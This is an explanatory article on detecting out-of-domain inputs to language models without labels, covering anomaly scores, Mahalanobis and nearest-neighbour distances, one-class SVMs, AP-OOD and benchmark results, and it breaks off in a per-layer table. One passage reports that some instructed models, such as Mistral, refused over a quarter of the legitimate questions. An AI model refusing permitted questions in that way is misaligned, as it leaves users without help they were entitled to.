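# Detecting out-of-domain inputs to language models without labels, using pre-trained transformer representations

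## What does it mean for an input to be out of domain, and what can be known without labels?

Out-of-domain detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning system receives an input unlike those its developers prepared it for. A system that detects such an input can decline to answer, ask the user to rephrase, or pass the case to a person, instead of treating the input as in-domain.

A banking assistant might sort each customer message into one of a fixed list of requests, such as showing a balance or moving money between accounts. If a customer types "can you tell me how to solve simple algebraic equations with one variable", no request on the list fits, but an ordinary classifier still divides all of its probability among the listed requests. If the opening words resemble those of common banking questions, the classifier can assign nearly all of the probability to one request,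 such as showing a balance, and the assistant then carries out that request.

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, describe a personal-finance assistant that fails in this way. To measure how common the failure was, they further trained BERT, an early transformer language model, on labelled examples of 150 kinds of request, and had it reject any query for which its highest probability fell below a threshold. The classifier identified the right kind of request for 96.2% of the queries it was meant to handle, but rejected only 52.3% of the queries it should have rejected. Users will inevitably send such queries, because most do not know exactly what a system supports.

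Assistants built on large language models have no fixed list of classes, but they still answer questions outside their remit. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions that turned each of 20 open-weight models into 21 special-purpose assistants, specifying what each assistant was allowed and forbidden to do. They then asked the models 3,351 off-topic exam questions. In English, Llama-3.3 (70 billion parameters) refused 69.7% of them and the smaller Llama-3.1 (8 billion) refused 25.5%. Qwen-3 (235 billion) refused 99.3% and still accepted 99% of legitimate questions. Mistral (24 billion) refused 99.9%, but it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered. Only some models of that period, then, handled plainly off-topic questions well when instructed to. In the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues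 (2026) argue that even very large models still need detection, because unfamiliar inputs can still lead to confident mistakes.

### A score and a threshold

In *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) assume that the developer has only a collection of unlabeled in-domain texts, D = {x₁, …, xₙ}, which represents what the system should handle. The developer doesn't know in advance what out-of-domain inputs will look like. The task is to decide whether a new text u comes from the same distribution as D.

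The detector consists of an anomaly score I(u), which should be higher the less u resembles the in-domain data, and a threshold ε:

- accept u as in-domain if I(u) ≤ ε;
- flag u as out-of-domain (OOD) if I(u) > ε.

The developer sets ε so that the detector accepts a chosen share of in-domain texts, usually 95%. This step needs no OOD examples either. One can compute the score for 1,000 held-out in-domain texts, sort the results, and set ε to the 950th. About one in-domain input in twenty will then trigger a false alarm, however good the score is. A better score reduces the number of OOD inputs the detector accepts at the same false-alarm rate, so the hard part is designing I.

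"In-domain" here refers to the deployment data, not the text the language model was originally trained on. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) make the same point about their own experiments in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*. A text can resemble either kind of data without resembling the other. BERT was trained on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, so a sentence about algebra is not unusual for it, but the sentence is out of domain for the bank. A message full of the bank's internal product codes might be in-domain even though BERT's training data contained nothing like it. A detector should therefore measure how the text compares with D rather than how familiar it is to the model in general.

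D therefore also defines the domain, so topics missing from D fall outside it. If the bank collected its texts in summer and customers ask about tax certificates in January, a detector that works correctly may well flag those questions.

### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

Papers on this subject use "unsupervised" to mean either that the developer has no examples of OOD inputs or that the in-domain texts have no task labels, such as intents, topics or sentiments. Below, "label-free detection" means detection under both conditions.

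In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023), Lang, Zheng and colleagues sort detectors into those that train on OOD data, those that use only labelled in-domain data, and those that use neither OOD data nor labels. *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text* (2022) uses the same division. Lang and colleagues say that language researchers had rarely studied detection without OOD data or labels, and cite the method of Xu and colleagues as one of the few examples.

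A detector trained on a sample of OOD inputs may fail on others, because people can type an unlimited variety of things and any sample covers only a small fraction of them. Class labels cost money, and many systems, such as summarisers, have no classes to annotate.

A developer who does have labels can train a classifier and use its lack of confidence as the anomaly score:

I(x) = −maxₖ p(k | x),

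where p(k | x) is the probability the classifier gives to class k. This is the maximum softmax probability method. No OOD example enters the calculation, so the method is "unsupervised" in the weaker sense, but it cannot run without labelled in-domain texts.

Methods described as "unsupervised" or "zero-shot" may still need labelled in-domain data. Lang and colleagues describe one detector as unsupervised but list it among the methods for labelled in-domain data. Uppaal and colleagues call their approach "zero-shot" because they leave the language model's weights unchanged. They present two scores under the same heading. One measures how far a text lies from its nearest neighbours in the in-domain data, which requires no labels. The other measures the distance to the average of each class, so a developer can compute it only if the in-domain texts have class labels.

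In one variant, a borderline case, Xu and colleagues train the model to tell in-domain texts from sentences in Wikipedia and books. They count this as unsupervised because the public sentences are unlabelled and carry no information about the OOD test inputs. That seems fair, though the public text does stand in for OOD examples.

### Semantic shift and background shift

An input can be unlike the in-domain data in more than one respect. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, split the features of a text into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which do not. In their notation a text x has features φ(x) = [φₛ(x); φ_b(x)], with the two parts independent, so that

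p(x) = p(φₛ(x)) · p(φ_b(x)).

Semantic shift is a change in the distribution of φₛ. For example, a flight-booking system might receive a request for meal vouchers, which has the same style as other requests but a new intent. Background shift is a change in the distribution of φ_b, as when a sentiment classifier built for film reviews receives book reviews. People praise books and films in much the same words ("best", "beautifully"), but the surrounding vocabulary differs.

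Real inputs often show both shifts at once, and Arora and colleagues classify each case by the more prominent one. They also concede that cleanly separating an input into independent parts is a simplification.

The distinction between semantic and background features depends on the task. For a system that predicts the sentiment of film reviews, sentiment is semantic and genre is background, but these roles reverse if the system predicts genre. The reviews are the same for both tasks, so which features matter cannot be determined from the unlabelled reviews alone, and this is a problem for a detector without labels.

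Detectors based on a classifier's confidence use p(y | x), which Arora and colleagues show is proportional to p(φₛ(x) | y) · p(y) under their assumptions. This expression has no background term, so background shift does not affect an ideal classifier's confidence. A detector that estimates p(x), by contrast, responds to all features, including irrelevant ones.

In one of their experiments, they fine-tuned a classifier on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and applied it to Yelp reviews of businesses. Its accuracy was 94.4% on Yelp and 93.8% on the film reviews, even though a detector based on word probabilities separated the two sources almost perfectly. A flag from a label-free detector therefore means that the text is unlike the in-domain data, but the system may still classify it correctly.

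Detectors that use only unlabelled inputs cannot catch some failures. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) formally distinguishes labelled data, which are samples from the joint distribution of inputs and labels, from unlabelled data, which are samples from the distribution of inputs only. If the correct output changes but the inputs do not, unlabelled inputs cannot reveal the change, which Yang and colleagues call concept shift. Their survey mentions the question "Which team does Messi play for?", which a model whose training ended before 2023 may answer with Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami. The question's text is the same before and after the transfer, so no score computed from it could flag the change.

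*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves a harsher limit, called label blindness. The theorem applies to models that learn compressed representations, which keep only what the unlabelled training objective requires. If that objective is statistically independent of the labels that define the in-distribution set, the representation contains no information about those labels and detection is certain to fail. Suppose a developer wants to accept only favourable film reviews, but the model's representation records genre and length and not sentiment. A detector using that representation can't distinguish unfavourable reviews from favourable ones, however many favourable reviews the developer collects.

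Strict independence is an extreme condition. A language model trained on broad text probably retains some information about most properties a developer could care about, certainly including sentiment. The paper also discusses approximate independence, where the dependence is close to zero, and this case is likely more relevant. The useful information may be present but weak compared with everything else the representation encodes.

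### What a pre-trained transformer supplies

To compute a score, the developer has to turn text into numbers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using information from other tokens. The vector that a layer produces for a token is called a hidden state.

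The model acquires its weights in pre-training, by predicting parts of large amounts of public text. BERT and its variant RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words, and most current large language models learned to predict the next token. Neither task requires human labels. The hope behind label-free detection is that the resulting hidden states already reflect topic, grammar and style, so that in-domain texts occupy a recognisable region and OOD texts tend to fall outside it.

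The base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which Xu and colleagues used, have 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each. A query of ten tokens yields 120 hidden states, or 92,160 numbers, and a longer query yields more. To compare texts of different lengths, one needs to reduce each text to a single vector, a step called pooling. At every layer, Xu and colleagues tried both taking the hidden state of a special marker added to the start of each text and averaging the hidden states of all tokens. One must still choose how to turn the resulting vectors into distances and which layers to use.

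### The SST and CLINC150 tests

Xu and colleagues evaluated their detectors on two tests that recur throughout the later literature.

In the SST test, the in-domain data are sentences from film reviews, drawn from the training part of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with the sentiment labels removed. A typical one is "there 's no disguising this as one of the worst films of the summer". At test time the detector has to separate unseen review sentences from 2,000 out-of-domain texts, 500 from each of four other corpora: 20 Newsgroups (posts to online discussion groups), Multi30K (image captions, such as "a trailer drives down a red brick road"), and RTE and SNLI (both built for testing whether one sentence follows from another). In this cross-corpus test, topic, vocabulary and style all change together, so a detector can do well on surface style alone.

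Larson and colleagues published the CLINC150 dataset with the experiment described earlier. It contains short queries to a digital assistant, covering 150 intents in ten areas such as banking, travel, cooking and small talk. Each intent has 100 training queries, so removing the intent labels leaves 15,000 unlabeled in-domain texts. The test set has 4,500 new in-domain queries, 30 per intent, and 1,000 OOD queries. For example, "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" is in-domain, but "how are my sports teams doing" is OOD because none of the 150 intents covers sports results.

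CLINC150 was designed so that its OOD queries are hard to tell apart from its in-domain ones. Crowd workers wrote both kinds. Some OOD queries were failed attempts to write a query for one of the dataset's intents. Others came from prompts on topics the researchers found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, though only about 69% of the queries collected with such prompts were actually out of scope. Style and length therefore help little, and a detector has to detect a new intent, which makes CLINC150 a same-domain test. The algebra question from the banking example is one of the OOD queries. Xu and colleagues report that a detector using one BERT layer classified it as in-domain, and they suggest that the familiar opening "can you tell me how to" was responsible.

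*Agentic Clustering* (2026), a paper on sorting texts into categories with language models, still evaluates on the same 4,500 and 1,000 CLINC150 test queries. But the same dataset can be used for different kinds of tests. Uppaal and colleagues use CLINC150 as the OOD data and 20 Newsgroups as the in-domain data. Telling assistant queries from newsgroup posts is a cross-corpus test, which is much easier.

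### Reading the numbers

Two of the four common measures are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn OOD text has a higher anomaly score than a randomly drawn in-domain text. It doesn't depend on a threshold. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD texts that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-domain texts, so lower is better.

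AUIN and AUOUT are areas under precision-recall curves. For AUIN, precision is the share of accepted texts that are in-domain, recall is the share of in-domain texts the detector accepts, and the area summarises precision over all levels of recall. AUOUT is the equivalent measure for flagged texts and the OOD class. Unlike AUROC, both depend on the proportion of each class in the test set. In CLINC150, 82% of the test queries are in-domain, so a random score gets an AUIN of about 82%.

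| Measure | Better | Random score on CLINC150 | Word-frequency baseline of Xu and colleagues on CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | higher | 50% | 58.5% |
| AUIN | higher | about 82% | 86.2% |
| AUOUT | higher | about 18% | 21.8% |
| FPR95 | lower | 95% | not reported |

The baseline in the last column represents each query by its word frequencies. Its AUIN is 86.2%, only about 4 points above the 82% that random scores would achieve. AUOUT is more informative than AUIN on this dataset.

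A detector can also have a fair AUROC and still perform poorly. On a same-domain test with news items, Uppaal and colleagues report an AUROC of 81.6% for the nearest-neighbour score on an unmodified RoBERTa. The same detector's FPR95 is 84.5%, so at the usual threshold it would miss more than four in five of the news items it should flag.

Papers also differ in which class they call "positive". Xu and colleagues, Uppaal and colleagues, and the survey by Lang and colleagues treat in-domain texts as positive, so a false positive is an OOD text that the detector accepted, and an FPR95 of 20% means that it accepted one OOD text in five. Arora and colleagues treat OOD texts as positive and report FAR95, the false alarm rate at 95% recall. A FAR95 of 20% means that the detector wrongly flags one in-domain text in five when its threshold catches 95% of the OOD texts. The direction of the score also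 varies, with a high score marking an OOD text for Xu and colleagues but an in-domain one for Uppaal and colleagues.

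## How does one hidden vector become an anomaly score?

To score a text using a single layer, a detector pools the hidden states of all the tokens into one vector z, then measures how far z lies from the vectors of the in-domain texts. Detectors can define this distance in several ways, each suited to in-domain data of a different shape.

### Pooling

If z is the hidden state of BERT's opening marker, it can depend on the whole text, because BERT computes each token's hidden state from all the tokens. BERT was also pre-trained to predict from this state whether one passage follows another. RoBERTa's pre-training omits that task, so it doesn't directly train the marker's state to summarize the text.

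The alternative is to average the hidden states of all S tokens:

z = (z₁ + … + z_S) / S.

Averaging the token vectors works with any transformer and uses every word, but each token contributes only 1/S of the result, where S is the number of tokens. In a 500-token article, one strange token barely changes the average.

In most current large language models, each token can use information only from the tokens before it, so a marker at the start would have the same hidden state whatever followed. Only the last token has access to the whole text, so developers often use its hidden state as z. But pre-training shapes this state to predict the next word, so it may depend heavily on how the text ends, such as whether it ends with a question mark.

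### Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest score is the Euclidean distance from the in-domain mean μ:

I(x) = ‖z − μ‖.

This treats all directions alike, which is fine if the in-domain vectors spread out equally in every direction. But in hidden states, some coordinates usually vary much more than others, and many are correlated.

The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to how much the in-domain data vary in that direction. Its square is

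I(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ),

where C is the covariance matrix, containing the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Ranking texts by this score is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance C. The score therefore works best when the in-domain vectors form a single, roughly elliptical cloud.

Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, with mean (0, 0), a variance of 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.9. The in-domain points form a long, narrow cloud along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both √2 ≈ 1.41 from the mean in Euclidean terms, but the first lies along the cloud and the second lies across it. Here C has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and its inverse has 1/0.19 on the diagonal and −0.9/0.19 elsewhere. The squared Mahalanobis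 distances are:

- for (1, 1): (1 + 1 − 1.8) / 0.19 ≈ 1.05;
- for (1, −1): (1 + 1 + 1.8) / 0.19 = 20.

Dividing each point's squared length, which is 2, by the variance in its direction gives the same numbers. The variance is 1.9 along the cloud and 0.1 across it, so the result is 2/1.9 ≈ 1.05 for (1, 1) and 2/0.1 = 20 for (1, −1). If the data are Gaussian, about 59% of in-domain points lie further out than (1, 1) by this measure, but only about one in 22,000 lies further out than (1, −1).

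With 768 coordinates, even in-domain texts have an average squared distance of about 768, so a raw score means little without the threshold for comparison.

Many papers use "Mahalanobis distance" to mean the class-based version, which takes the smallest distance to any class mean and so needs labels. A label-free detector uses one mean and one covariance matrix for all in-domain texts.

### Estimating the covariance matrix

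A covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 free entries, and the developer has to estimate all of them from the in-domain texts. Once their mean is subtracted, n vectors can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so with 768 texts or fewer, at least one direction has an estimated variance of exactly zero. C then has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis distance can't be computed because it divides by that variance. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports the same limit for a model whose hidden states have 1,024 numbers. One of the scores it compares fits an additional covariance matrix to auxiliary texts, and that score could not be computed with fewer than 1,024 of them.

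With only somewhat more texts than coordinates, C is invertible but inaccurate. Estimates from small samples tend to make the smallest variances too small, and the Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the directions with those variances, so a harmless deviation can produce a very large score. *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc) similarly criticizes image-network detectors for estimating a high-dimensional Gaussian density from too few observations.

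The usual remedy is to regularise the matrix by mixing it with a multiple of the identity matrix:

C_α = (1 − α) C + α v I,

where v is the average variance and α lies between 0 and 1. In the two-coordinate example, α = 0.1 raises the variance across the cloud from 0.1 to 0.19. The squared distance of (1, −1) falls from 20 to about 10.5, while that of (1, 1) hardly changes. At α = 1 both points score 2, and the detector is back to ranking by Euclidean distance. A developer without OOD examples can't choose α by detection accuracy, but can choose the value that makes the fitted Gaussian predict held-out in-domain texts best.

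### When does the Mahalanobis distance work?

Even with plenty of data, the same formula can work well on one model and badly on another. To study why, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz applied several Mahalanobis detectors to many pre-trained image models in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025). They used ImageNet photographs as the in-domain data and five other image collections as OOD data. Detection performance varied widely between models, and a model's ImageNet classification accuracy did not predict it well.

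Part of their analysis splits the squared distance into one term per direction:

I(x) = ∑ᵢ (uᵢᵀ(z − μ))² / λᵢ,

where the uᵢ are the main axes of the in-domain cloud and λᵢ is the variance along each. Janiak and colleagues repeated the detection using only the directions with the highest variance, and then only those with the lowest. Some models needed just a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of them. For one model, most of the useful signal came from the low-variance end. Those are also the directions where the estimates are least reliable, so a developer who discards them to stabilise the covariance matrix may discard the signal too.

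Janiak and colleagues also found two properties of the in-domain vectors that together predicted performance. The local intrinsic dimension, m, is roughly the number of directions in which the points vary within a small neighbourhood, and |s| describes how steeply the variances within each class fall from the largest direction to the smallest. Lower values of the product m·|s| went with better detection, with a reported correlation of about 0.85 in magnitude. Their explanation is that the two properties can compensate for each other. Classes have to be very compact for detection to work if in-domain points vary in few directions locally, but they can be looser if the points vary in many, because an OOD input then has more ways to deviate.

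A developer without labels can't use this predictor directly, because computing |s| requires class labels. For the version with one mean and one covariance matrix, performance mainly followed the shape of the whole dataset rather than how compact its classes were.

Vector length also affects how well the detector works. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced some of the inconsistency between image models to large differences in vector length, which a Gaussian distribution fits badly. It recommends dividing each vector by its length before computing the distance. Janiak and colleagues generalise this to z / ‖z‖ᵇ, where b = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and b = 1 gives it length 1, and they choose b from the in-domain data. Averaged over 12 models and five OOD collections, the class-based Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 37.2% with unchanged vectors, 36.0% with b = 1 and 35.3% with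 the chosen b. The improvement is small, and rescaling doesn't make the detector work well on a model whose representation suits it badly.

None of these experiments used text, and Janiak and colleagues list testing only on ImageNet and image models as a limitation. The formula gives extra weight to low-variance directions for any kind of input, but it is not yet known whether m·|s| also predicts detection in language models.

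### Nearest neighbours and learned boundaries

A single mean also works poorly when the in-domain texts form separate groups. For example, if an assistant handles only banking and cooking, the banking queries might cluster around −5 on a single coordinate and the cooking queries around 5. The mean would then be 0, in the gap between them. An OOD query at 0 would get a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the lowest possible score, and regularising the covariance wouldn't change that. CLINC150 has 150 intents, so it could well have many such gaps.

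The nearest-neighbour score avoids this by using no mean at all:

I(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest in-domain vector. The query at 0 now scores about 5, while a typical banking query scores close to zero. The method assumes only that in-domain texts have other in-domain texts near them. With k = 1, a single stray text in the collection is enough to make everything around it look normal. With a large k, small groups suffer instead: if only 20 of the collected texts concern lost cards and k = 50, every lost-card query lies far from its 50th neighbour. And the distance is usually Euclidean, so it ignores the correlations that separated (1, 1) from (1, −1).

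One can also learn a boundary around the data. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) first maps the vectors into another space with a function φ, and then finds a plane that separates most of them from the origin by as wide a margin as possible. It minimises

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) ∑ᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ⟨w, φ(zᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

and the anomaly score is I(x) = ρ − ⟨w, φ(z)⟩, which is positive outside the boundary. The ξᵢ allow some in-domain texts to fall on the wrong side, and ν, between 0 and 1, is an upper limit on their share. In practice one never computes φ. A kernel function gives the similarity of two texts directly, and the score compares the new text with a weighted subset of the in-domain ones. With the common Gaussian kernel, the boundary can curve around several separate groups. Xu and colleagues used a one-class SVM for their single-layer detectors, having found that it worked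 better than alternatives such as isolation forests.

Support vector data description (SVDD) fits a sphere in place of a plane. It looks for the centre a and radius R that minimise

R² + (1/νn) ∑ᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(zᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

and scores a text by I(x) = ‖φ(z) − a‖² − R². If φ leaves the vectors unchanged, this ranks texts by their Euclidean distance from a. With a Gaussian kernel, SVDD and the one-class SVM are equivalent. A later version, Deep SVDD, trains a neural network to map the in-domain vectors into a small sphere.

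Xu and colleagues suspected that a sphere would fit hidden states poorly, so they used an ellipsoid instead. Finding the best ellipsoid is hard in so many dimensions because it means optimising a whole matrix as well as a centre. They therefore took the centre and shape from the sample mean and covariance of the in-domain vectors, which gives the Mahalanobis distance again, and used a one-class SVM to weight the distances from different layers.

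### Soft clustering

Nearest-neighbour detection requires the developer to store every in-domain vector and compare each new text with all of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (Gulati, Dong and colleagues, 2024) replaces these vectors with a smaller set of cluster centres. Unlike ordinary k-means clustering, which assigns each text to one centre, its NNK-Means method describes each text as a combination of several nearby centres, with weights that can't be negative. Training alternates between finding the best weights for each in-domain text and moving the centres to reduce the remaining error.

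A new text with vector q gets the same treatment. The detector picks the set S of its nearest centres, finds the non-negative weights θ that reconstruct it best, and uses the error as its score:

I(x) = ½ θᵀK_SS θ − θᵀK_Sq.

K_SS contains the similarities among the centres, and K_Sq contains the similarities between the centres and the new text. The score is low when a few centres together represent the new text well. This method requires that combinations of stored centres can describe the in-domain data, but the data need not form a single cloud.

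The entropy-constrained version, EC-NNK-Means, also chooses the number of centres. It starts with many, favours the ones that many texts use, and removes any that no text uses. On CLINC150, the original method stored 2,000 centres instead of 15,000 vectors, or 87% fewer. Scoring the test queries took 0.59 seconds with EC-NNK-Means and 7.01 seconds with nearest neighbours, excluding the time to compute the hidden states. On posts from 20 Newsgroups, fewer than 100 centres performed about as well as 2,000.

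Gulati and colleagues group their results into "label-aware" and "label-blind" methods. Among the label-blind methods, EC-NNK-Means reaches an AUROC of 98.2% on CLINC150, against 97.9% for nearest neighbours. Both methods compute their scores without labels, but they use vectors from an encoder that the researchers had fine-tuned on the intent labels, so these results still depend on labels.

They also used 20 Newsgroups to test a sentence encoder without that fine-tuning. They treated a quarter, half or three quarters of the 20 discussion groups as in-domain and the rest as OOD.

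| AUROC, % (higher is better) | 25% of groups in-domain | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | 71.8 | 69.1 | 67.6 |
| k-means | 70.4 | 68.6 | 67.4 |
| NNK-Means | 75.5 | 72.5 | 69.5 |
| EC-NNK-Means | 75.0 | 70.4 | 67.8 |
| Mahalanobis, one mean per group (needs labels) | 62.8 | 58.8 | 57.6 |

The advantage of EC-NNK-Means, a soft clustering method, over nearest neighbours shrinks from about 3 points to almost nothing as the in-domain set becomes more varied. The researchers chose the number of centres by AUROC on validation data that included OOD groups, but fixed k at 1 for the nearest-neighbour score. A developer without OOD examples couldn't tune the method this way.

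The Mahalanobis score did worst even though it used the labels. Having too few texts to estimate the covariance matrix could be part of the reason. But the score trailed nearest neighbours by about as much with three quarters of the groups (roughly 11,000 texts) as with one quarter, so that can't be the whole reason.

Some of the apparent mistakes are reasonable. In one test, the in-domain groups included one for classified advertisements. A post offering amplifier boards for sale reads like any other advertisement, but it counted as OOD because it came from a medical group. Its reconstruction error was 0.20, lower than the 0.44 for an in-domain advertisement for beekeeping equipment.

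### When averaging hides the anomaly

Every score so far starts from one pooled vector, and pooling can remove the anomaly before any distance is computed. Hofmann and colleagues give a toy example in which each in-domain text has two tokens, with hidden states near (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each OOD text also has two tokens, with hidden states near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No OOD token resembles an in-domain token, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no score that uses only the average can separate them.

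The method in their paper, AP-OOD, changes how the Mahalanobis distance pools the tokens. It starts from the fact that one can write the inverse covariance matrix as a sum over D vectors, where D is the number of coordinates, so that

(z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) = ∑ⱼ (wⱼᵀz − wⱼᵀμ)².

One possible choice is wⱼ = uⱼ/√λⱼ, which gives the split by main axes shown earlier. In the ordinary distance, z is the same plain average in every term. AP-OOD computes a separate weighted average for each wⱼ, using attention, the mechanism by which transformers decide how much each token draws on the others. Token s gets the weight

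aⱼₛ = exp(β wⱼᵀzₛ) / ∑ₜ exp(β wⱼᵀzₜ),

so tokens that point in the direction of wⱼ count for more, and a larger β makes the difference sharper. The pooled vector is zⱼ = ∑ₛ aⱼₛ zₛ. Applying the same weighting to all tokens of all in-domain texts together gives a reference vector μⱼ, and the score is

I(x) = ∑ⱼ (wⱼᵀzⱼ − wⱼᵀμⱼ)², with j running from 1 to M.

Each term is called a head, and in the full version a head can have several vectors.

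In the toy case, with one head, w = (1, 1), β = 1 and no noise, the products wᵀzₛ for an in-domain text are 2 and −2. Their weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, so wᵀz is about 1.93. Pooling all the in-domain tokens gives the same value, so the text scores 0. For an OOD text, both products are 0, so wᵀz is 0 and the score is 1.93² ≈ 3.7. With β = 0, both kinds of text would score 0.

AP-OOD keeps the transformer frozen and learns the vectors wⱼ from in-domain texts by minimising the average score minus ∑ⱼ log ‖wⱼ‖². Without the logarithm term, training could minimise the average score by shrinking every wⱼ to zero. In the toy experiment, which used a slightly different similarity measure in the weights, training moved w to the position of one of the two in-domain tokens.

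Setting β = 0 shows how AP-OOD relates to the Mahalanobis distance. Every exponential is then exp(0) = 1, so each of the S tokens gets the weight 1/S and every zⱼ becomes the plain average z. Every μⱼ likewise becomes the ordinary mean μ if all texts have the same length; otherwise, longer texts count for more. With equal lengths and M = D, the score is ∑ⱼ (wⱼᵀz − wⱼᵀμ)², which is the squared Mahalanobis distance if the wⱼ match the covariance matrix.

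Training may not produce that match. With β = 0 and one vector per head, the loss for each head is lowest when wⱼ points in the direction of least variance, and nothing makes the heads cover the other directions. The two detectors can therefore behave differently even though one formula is a special case of the other. In the summarisation test below, AP-OOD trained with β = 0 had a mean FPR95 of 58.6%, compared with 39.7% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

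#### Results on summarisation

For their main test, Hofmann and colleagues used PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on XSUM, a collection of BBC news articles with short summaries. They trained AP-OOD on the hidden states of 100,000 XSUM texts. The OOD texts came from CNN and the Daily Mail, the Newsroom collection of 38 news publishers, Reddit, and SAMSum, a collection of casual dialogues. The table gives the FPR95 of detectors that use the hidden states of the input text.

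| FPR95, % (lower is better) | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 99.39 | 88.49 | 51.26 | 3.09 | 60.56 |
| Mahalanobis | 92.16 | 64.02 | 2.43 | 0.17 | 39.69 |
| Deep SVDD | 74.20 | 36.05 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 27.84 |
| AP-OOD | 12.88 | 5.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.67 |

The Mahalanobis distance already caught nearly all of the Reddit and SAMSum texts. AP-OOD's advantage comes from the news collections, where the OOD texts are the same kind as the in-domain ones and the other detectors missed many or most of them. With hidden states from the generated summaries, the improvement was smaller but still large, from 32.33% for Deep SVDD to 16.26% for AP-OOD. Nearest neighbours did slightly better than Mahalanobis with these hidden states, so the ranking of those two depends on the choice of hidden states.

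Hofmann and colleagues trained AP-OOD without OOD texts in this test, but they used some to configure it, choosing β and the number of heads by how well each setting detected general web text. They describe the method as fairly insensitive to β between 0.25 and 2, and the average AUROC supports this, staying above 95%. But in a separate comparison, the mean FPR95 rose from 3.96% at β = 0.25 to 18.16% at β = 2, and on CNN/Daily Mail alone it rose from 11% to 63%. A developer with only in-domain text might not find a setting as good as theirs.

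It is also unclear whether AP-OOD works by spotting individual strange tokens, as the toy case suggests. When the researchers inspected the attention weights on some generated summaries, they could not easily trace the anomaly to a single token or small group.

Computing the score adds modestly to the encoder's running time. For a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens, the PEGASUS encoder took 28 milliseconds, AP-OOD took 6.6, and the Mahalanobis distance took 0.5.

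#### Translation and other models

The gain was much smaller for a transformer that the researchers trained to translate English into French. The abstract reports that mean FPR95 over eight OOD collections, including legal, medical and religious texts, fell from 77.08% for a baseline that uses the model's word probabilities to 70.37% for AP-OOD. Among the rival methods that used hidden states, the nearest-neighbour score did best, with 80.27% on the input side and 81.10% on the output side, compared with 75.25% and 70.37% for AP-OOD. Even the best detector accepted about seven in ten OOD texts. It accepted 26% of texts about information technology but 94% of one set of news sentences.

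AP-OOD also gave the best results in a test on recordings of industrial machines, where its FPR95 was 22.35%.

The remaining language experiment used Pythia-160M, a small model that predicts the next token. The in-domain data came from the Pile, the broad mixture of public text used to pre-train Pythia. AP-OOD had a mean AUROC of 86.7%, compared with 69.3% for Deep SVDD, 67.8% for Mahalanobis and 65.3% for nearest neighbours. On posts from the forum 4chan, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 35.3%, which is worse than chance and means it tended to rate the posts as more normal than text from the Pile. Perhaps the Pile's many sources form separate groups and the posts fall nearer to the overall mean, but the researchers did not test this. AP-OOD raised the AUROC on these posts to 88.0%, but at the usual threshold it still accepted 88% of them as in-domain, along with 91% of the companies'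 annual reports.

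## Which layers carry the signal, and how can they be combined?

A 12-layer transformer turns every text into 12 pooled vectors, one per layer, and a detector can compute its score from any of them. The choice could matter because the layers capture different information. Xu and colleagues cite earlier tests of what information can be recovered from each layer of BERT. The lower layers mostly captured surface features such as the words used, the middle layers captured grammar, and the upper layers captured meaning. An OOD text might be unusual in only one of these respects.

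### Results for single layers

Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a separate one-class SVM on each layer of frozen BERT and RoBERTa, once with opening-marker pooling and once with token-average pooling. The table gives the AUROC in percent for each layer, from layer 1, just above the word embeddings, to layer 12, the top layer.

| Layer | SST: BERT, marker | SST: RoBERTa, marker | CLINC150: BERT, marker | CLINC150: RoBERTa, marker | SST: BERT, average | SST: RoBERTa, average | CLINC150: BERT, average | CLINC150: RoBERTa, average |
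|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 60.9 | 55.6 | 63.5 | 71.0 | 64.6 | 58.5 |
| 2 | 62.6 | 75.7 | 60.4 | 55.6 | 63.2 | 68.8 | 58.6 | 59.9 |
| 3 | 65.8 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 51.0 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 |
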